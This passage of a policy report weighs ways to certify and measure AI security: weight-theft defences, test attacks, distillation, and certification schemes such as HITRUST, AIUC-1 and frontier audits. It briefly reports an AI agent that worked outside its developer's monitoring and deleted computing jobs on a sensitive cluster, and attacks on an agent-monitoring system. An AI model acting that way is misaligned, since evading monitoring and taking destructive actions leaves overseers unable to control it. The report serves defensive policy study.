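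The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and up to $1 billion to spend over several years. The weights would stay in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Only approved, signed code could run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would slow a theft even if every other defence failed. Staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

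Thiergart and colleagues wrote the requirements as additions to NIST's existing catalogue of controls, so an assessor could check many of them in the usual way. But this version of the requirements mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and a company that met all of them would still need many other controls to reach SL5. Some of the necessary technology is also missing. Current AI chips do not fully protect weights from a compromised host computer, and their makers do not claim that the chips resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

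The draft would let a company's own security chief or site security manager accredit its buildings. That may be practical for a developer that wants to protect itself, but a buyer would have to rely on the developer's own assessment at the level where a false claim matters most.

Anthropic has tried some of this. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much this reduced productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on equally strong physical security. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", which is the assurance an attacker-based certificate would give.

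A second prototype checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, because a thief inside the company's systems could hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such checks as a step from SL3 to SL4, with the aim of making covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours. An assessor could test such a system by altering some answers and counting how many it flags.

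### Document reviews and test attacks

An assessor can review a developer's documents or hire skilled testers to try to steal the weights. The testers could try to take a dummy file of the same size to avoid risking the real weights. Document review and testing reveal different things about each control.

| Control | What documents can establish | What a test attack can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | The rule and its official exceptions | Whether one stolen account is enough in practice |
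| Limit on outgoing data | The chosen limit | How much of the dummy file leaves before anyone reacts |
| Few copies of the weights | The official inventory | Whether the testers can find a copy that is not in it |
| Staff vetting | Which checks each person passed | Little, because testers cannot lawfully threaten staff |

Document reviews can cover more than tests do and can find a design flaw before anyone builds the system, but they are weak evidence that controls work together or that staff respond to alerts. An example from a related problem shows what testing adds. According to ai.rud.is, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

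RAND would require both methods, with harder tests at higher levels. SL2 would require outside reviews. At SL3, an elite, well-funded outside team would see the system's design and code, and would also test what an insider could do. At SL4, the developer would run repeated attempts to extract the weights and use testers with intelligence agency experience.

A successful test attack is strong evidence that a system falls short of its claimed security level, because real attackers at that level could presumably do the same. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system meets the level. Suppose 10 of 100 systems could resist a determined state attacker, and testers break into half of the other 90. Of the 55 systems that pass, only 10 could resist the state attacker, so passing the test raises the chance that a system could do so from 10% to 18%.

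Testers miss so much partly because they put in far less effort than a state attacker could. Ten testers put in 2.5 person-years over three months, while the attacker in the SL5 draft would put in 2,000 over two years. State services may also hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and they can bribe or blackmail employees, place an agent in a job or tamper with a supplier's products. RAND identifies eight methods of attack that are probably feasible only for leading state services, and commercial testers could not realistically try most of them.

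An assessor can narrow this gap by giving the testers some access at the start, such as an administrator's account (as if a spy had recruited the administrator) or control of one security layer. They can then test the remaining defences without first finding an unknown flaw.

It also tests whether the layers are independent, which matters a great deal at SL4 and SL5. If each layer independently fails 20% of the time, two layers both fail 4% of the time and eight fail together about once in 390,000 attempts. But if a single login system controls all eight, and an attacker can take over that system 1% of the time, adding more layers cannot reduce the risk below 1%.

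Test results also depend on assumptions that may not stay true. Limits on outgoing data rely on weights being very large files, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that a thief could shrink them more than 16-fold with little loss of quality.

### Copying a model through its interface

A competitor can copy a model without stealing its weights, by training an imitation on its answers (distillation). In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of doing this. According to the agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They allegedly spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers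 and shared subscriptions to avoid detection.

Distillation causes a loss similar to weight theft. A thief with the weights can immediately run an exact copy without the developer's monitoring, while a company that distils the model has to pay for training and gets an imitation, probably with gaps. But for a developer worried about losing its lead, six good imitations could be worse than one stolen copy that a foreign intelligence service keeps to itself.

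A certificate based on RAND's levels would only partly cover distillation, which copies a model through its interface. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack methods, and SL3 limits how many queries a customer can make with the same credentials. But RAND treats the misuse of legitimate interfaces in general as outside its scope, and a limit on each account does little against a company that uses thousands of accounts. Section 1513 covers the theft of AI systems and data but does not mention distillation. A certificate for weight security should therefore state whether it covers distillation, or buyers may assume it does.

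Protection against distillation is in some ways easier to test than protection against theft, because a tester with the developer's permission can lawfully do much of what an attacker does. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves another model's performance in areas such as coding or hacking. Its defences shorten or paraphrase the reasoning that customers see. Anthropic has already run a version of this test by training models on transcripts from its own service. The defences clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

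An independent assessor could repeat the experiment through ordinary customer accounts and record how long the developer takes to notice. The main limitation is scale, since 10,000 transcripts are far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the alleged campaigns.

Protecting only the interface could make weight theft more likely. Anthropic expects its weights to become more attractive to thieves as it closes legitimate routes to its models' abilities. Protecting the interface and the weights still doesn't protect the research ideas behind a model, which an employee can pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for those ideas.

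### The record of thefts

As of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND counts at least one permanent leak of a model that was then among the most capable, and arguably a second. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in 2024. The two accounts are compatible if "theft" excludes leaks by people who had permission to hold the weights.

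The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so even the victims might not yet know about thefts from the past few years.

Copying is also harder to notice than damage. ai.rud.is reports that an AI agent at Anthropic, working outside the company's monitoring, deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, whereas copying a file would have left the original in place. In another case, contractors used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, but they did not get the weights. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and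 ended it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Reporting rules could make it harder for developers to keep weight theft secret. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, classifies the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". If the law required developers to report such incidents, they would have to disclose the thefts they knew about, but thefts they had not noticed would still go unreported.

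Even complete records would cover very few companies. Suppose ten developers have each held weights worth stealing for five years, with no publicly confirmed theft. At the usual 95% confidence level, those 50 developer-years would be consistent with a rate of public thefts as high as 6% per developer per year. If only one theft in five becomes public, the true rate could be nearly 30%. It could also be close to zero, and the public record would not show whether a certificate had halved the risk or done nothing.

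## Certification schemes for AI security and how their effect could be measured

Several organisations already certify AI systems or the companies that run them, and researchers have proposed a more demanding audit for leading developers. None of these certifiers has published good evidence that its certificate prevents poisoning, tampering or theft.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | HITRUST's AI certificate | Frontier AI audits (proposed) |
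|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation manages AI | A particular AI agent | The security of an AI system in use | A leading developer as a whole |
| Who assesses | An accredited certification body | The scheme's owner and an outside auditor | An outside assessor, with a review by HITRUST | Independent audit firms |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company | The company at lower levels, someone else at higher ones |
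| How often | Every three years, with yearly checks | Every year, with quarterly tests | Every one or two years | From a single audit to continuous monitoring |
| Does the assessor attempt attacks? | Not as a rule | Yes | No, the company arranges its own tests | Yes |
| Public outcome data | None apparent | None apparent | A breach rate for all HITRUST certificates together | None yet |

### ISO/IEC 42001

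ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. The certification audit has two stages. In the second, auditors interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence, which typically takes one to three weeks according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. According to its *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the certificate lasts three years and the yearly checks take a third as long as the first audit.

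A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers, which ISO (2025) presents as a way to ensure that they are competent and rigorous. The standard also limits what else certifiers can sell to their clients. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, treats selling risk management to a certification client as a conflict of interest, although a certifier may still teach generic public courses. This limit gives certifiers one less reason to be lenient, but the company still chooses and pays its certifier.

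Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 is aimed at an organisation's management system rather than the behaviour of an AI agent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore weak evidence about whether training data has been poisoned.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, launched in 2025, certifies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its publisher is a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

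1. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the company close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent and records how it responds.
4. The outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

Sensiba, another audit firm, says the attacks involve thousands of prompts and that auditors also review code, configuration and logs. The tests look for problems such as data leaks, unsafe actions and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads). AIUC repeats the technical tests and updates the standard at least every quarter. CMMC has adapted much more slowly. Schellman does not mention searching for backdoors or trying to copy weights, so the certificate is probably weak evidence about the risk of backdoors or weight theft.

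AIUC also sells liability insurance for AI vendors and their customers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, because the insurer tracks what goes wrong and can insist on precautions.

Zeltser mainly criticizes AIUC for having too many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also decides which agent to certify and picks the auditor. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

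How well that reply works depends on the size of the losses and who pays them. Suppose AIUC would earn $50,000 a year by certifying and insuring a weak agent, and the weakness adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $1 million claim. The extra claims would cost $20,000 a year on average, so leniency would still be profitable. If the weakness added 10 percentage points, the extra claims would average $100,000 a year and AIUC would lose money. The deterrent would be weaker if another insurer covered the claims and AIUC only earned a commission. Insurance also gives no incentive to prevent harm that nobody discovers, such as a dormant backdoor or an unnoticed theft.

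AIUC's claims records could eventually be useful evidence. If only certified agents can get the insurance, the records won't include an uncertified group for comparison. AIUC could still publish whether agents that did badly in the quarterly tests led to more claims.

### HITRUST's AI certificate

HITRUST's certificate comes closest to covering the three dangers considered here. It has up to 44 requirements that address 13 threats, including data poisoning, model tampering and model theft. A company must pass one of HITRUST's ordinary security assessments at the same time, because an attacker can reach a model through the network around it. Companies that build models but do not run them as a service cannot apply.

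Much of the protection against poisoning depends on whoever trained the model. HITRUST therefore lets a company reuse results from its supplier's HITRUST assessment for all or part of 25 of the 44 requirements. This suits the AI supply chain well, but it works only if the supplier takes part. A mistake in one large supplier's assessment would also carry over to every certificate that relies on it.

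The company hires an approved assessor and buys the report from HITRUST. According to HITRUST (2024), the certificate lasts one year, or two years with a check halfway. The company must arrange test attacks on its own system at least once a year and before it deploys a new model. The assessor checks the reports of these attacks but does not have to carry out any.

A company can earn the one-year certificate despite serious gaps, because its scores on the AI requirements only have to average at least 83 out of 100. A company that scored 100 on 37 requirements and zero on the other seven would average 84. It might have to promise improvements, but it could still pass without checking where its models came from.

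HITRUST argues that its certificates are more reliable than reports that assessors issue themselves, because its own staff review every assessment. HITRUST (2026) says it returned 14.2% of submissions to assessors in 2025. The reviewers' most common queries concerned requirements that the assessor had marked as not applicable. This is decent evidence that the reviews catch errors in the assessors' records, but the reviewers do not repeat the tests at the company.

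HITRUST is also the only one of these organisations that publishes outcomes. It says that 99.62% of certified environments did not report a breach in 2025, and contrasts this with surveys in which at least 40% of companies had suffered one, including the UK government survey that also counts attempted attacks. None of the 50 largest US health data breaches of 2025 happened in a certified environment, but HITRUST does not say how many would be expected to if certification had no effect. If 2% of the environments at risk were certified, there would still be a 36% chance of finding none among the 50.

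No separate breach rate for the AI certificate appears to be public. TechIntelPro reports that the certificate covers over 97% of the AI attack techniques HITRUST has observed. That figure comes from matching techniques to requirements, so it does not measure how many attacks the requirements stopped.

### Assurance levels for leading developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for companies that train the most capable models and keep the weights private. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how secure the company is. An auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's security is poor. RAND's levels describe which attackers a system should stop, so a buyer would need to know both levels. A claim to meet SL3 deserves much less confidence after a three-week audit than after years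 of unrestricted access.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Obvious gaps in safeguards and documents | Differences between documents and actual practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Careless practice and basic security failures in the areas they sample | Problems in other areas; deliberate concealment |
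| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Sabotaged monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might be possible in 2027 with enough investment.

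They want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can give a misleading picture of the rest. A developer may protect its public service well but its model weights poorly by comparison, and an audit of the service alone would miss this. The developer may also change a model or its safeguards soon after the audit, so certificates should automatically lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changes.

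At the lower levels, the developer may pay its auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the findings, but at AAL-3 someone else must pay. Brundage and colleagues want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grows much further, because letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems elsewhere.

AAL-2 has an important weakness for a government buyer because its auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. False reports are one of the main things CMMC's outside assessments were supposed to catch. The proposal also relies on comparisons with other industries, and nobody has tested whether higher assurance levels lead to fewer incidents. Many of its co-authors, including two at AIUC, work for organisations that could gain from wider use of audits.

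### How many firms a study would need

Suppose a study follows equal numbers of certified and uncertified firms for a year. If a share *p*₁ of the uncertified firms and *p*₂ of the certified firms have an incident, the number of firms needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table shows the number of firms needed to detect a halving of incidents.

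| Uncertified firms with an incident each year | Certified firms with an incident each year | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.38% (the rate HITRUST reports for its certified environments) | 0.19% | 12,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

In every row, the study would have to observe about 70 incidents in total. Ordinary breaches at suppliers are common enough for this, and the US defence industry has enough contractors. Theft of weights from leading developers is too rare. Suppose ten developers each faced a 6% yearly chance of a theft that became public, the highest rate consistent with the record so far, and certification halved that chance for five of them. The study would need about 750 developer-years in each group, which would take 150 years.

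The figures in the table are also minimums. If certification cut the incident rate from 5% to 4%, a study would need about 6,700 firms in each group. If a lottery offered certification to firms and only half accepted, the study would need about 4,200 in each group to detect a halving of the incident rate among the firms that accepted. These numbers rise further if firms notice only some of their incidents.

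Many AI suppliers depend on the same few models, so a backdoor in one popular model could affect hundreds of firms at once. This would violate the formula's assumption that incidents are independent. If most of the affected firms happened to be certified, certification would look harmful. Researchers could reduce this problem by holding a separate lottery among the users of each model, so that a shared failure would affect both groups about equally.

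Studies can be much smaller if they measure something more common than a breach. If hired testers could break into 30% of uncertified firms and 15% of certified ones, about 120 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

### Feasible studies

A government that certifies AI suppliers could build several kinds of study into the scheme.

| Design | What it could reveal | Main extra cost |
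|---|---|---|
| Introduce certification in stages, with a lottery for the order | Whether certification reduces incidents | Some suppliers wait longer for any protection it gives |
| Assign assessors at random | Whether some assessors are more lenient than others | Matching assessors with work they understand |
| Repeat a sample of assessments | How often assessors pass suppliers that lack a control | The fees for the second assessments |
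| Plant flaws for assessors to find | Which problems assessors can detect | Building safe test systems |
| Require incident reports and link them to certificate levels | Whether higher levels predict fewer incidents | A shared database and suppliers' time |

A staged introduction would work like the lottery suggested for restarting CMMC. The Department of Defense estimates that a full Level 2 assessment costs about $102,000, so certifying a first group of 900 suppliers would cost about $92 million, but suppliers would pay this under a compulsory scheme anyway. The main harm from the study itself would be the delay. If certification halved a 5% incident rate, the group that waited a year would suffer about 22 incidents that earlier certification would have prevented, but some suppliers have to wait anyway when there are too few assessors. Suppliers in the later group may start to prepare before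 their turn, which would make certification look less effective than it is.

Randomly assigning assessors to firms would require far fewer firms. If one assessor passed 95% of its clients and another passed 80%, about 75 clients each would be enough to detect the difference. Because the assignment was random, the only likely explanations would be chance or a difference in how strict the assessors were. The government could also test whether strict assessment prevents harm by checking whether the stricter assessor's clients later had fewer incidents, but that would require thousands of firms.

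Pass rates alone cannot show which assessor is right, so the government would need to repeat some assessments. If a second assessment costs $31,000, the department's estimate of a Level 2 assessor's fee, repeating a fifth of them would add about $6,200 per certificate. Rechecking only the most important controls would be cheaper. If changing who pays assessors cut wrongly awarded passes from 30% to 15%, the government would have to repeat about 120 assessments under each payment arrangement to detect the fall, at a total cost of about $7.4 million. An effect this large is realistic, since Gujarat's reform cut false reports by about 80%.

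Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees US financial auditors, which could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be well placed to run repeat checks and tests with planted flaws.

Planted flaws are especially useful for testing audits of the leading developers, because there are too few of these developers for a study of incidents. A few senior staff at each developer could agree to hide ten problems before an audit, such as an unlisted copy of a dummy weights file, an account with too much access or a marked document in a training set. Ten developers would provide 100 tests in one round. If auditors found 90 of the 100 problems, the true detection rate would probably be between about 82% and 95%. That range would be wider if the same auditor checked several developers. The developers would have to use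 dummy files and isolated systems so that the planted flaws did not help a thief. The results would not show whether fixing these weaknesses would stop a state attacker.

Linked incident reports would be the cheapest way to learn whether a certificate predicts incidents, and would supply some of the effectiveness metrics that Section 1513 requires. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public list, to check which risks audits should cover. However, such lists cannot be used to calculate an incident rate without a count of suppliers that had no incidents. Even with that count, a selection effect could explain any difference in incident rates between certification levels.

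The reports should also include near misses, such as an employee account that reached the weights without permission. Brundage and colleagues note that in industries such as aviation, near misses are often early warnings of later failures. If near misses were 20 times as common as thefts, a study that counted them would need about a twentieth as many firms. To correct for differences in how well suppliers detect near misses, the government would have to check the logs of a random sample of suppliers and count the near misses that each had failed to report.
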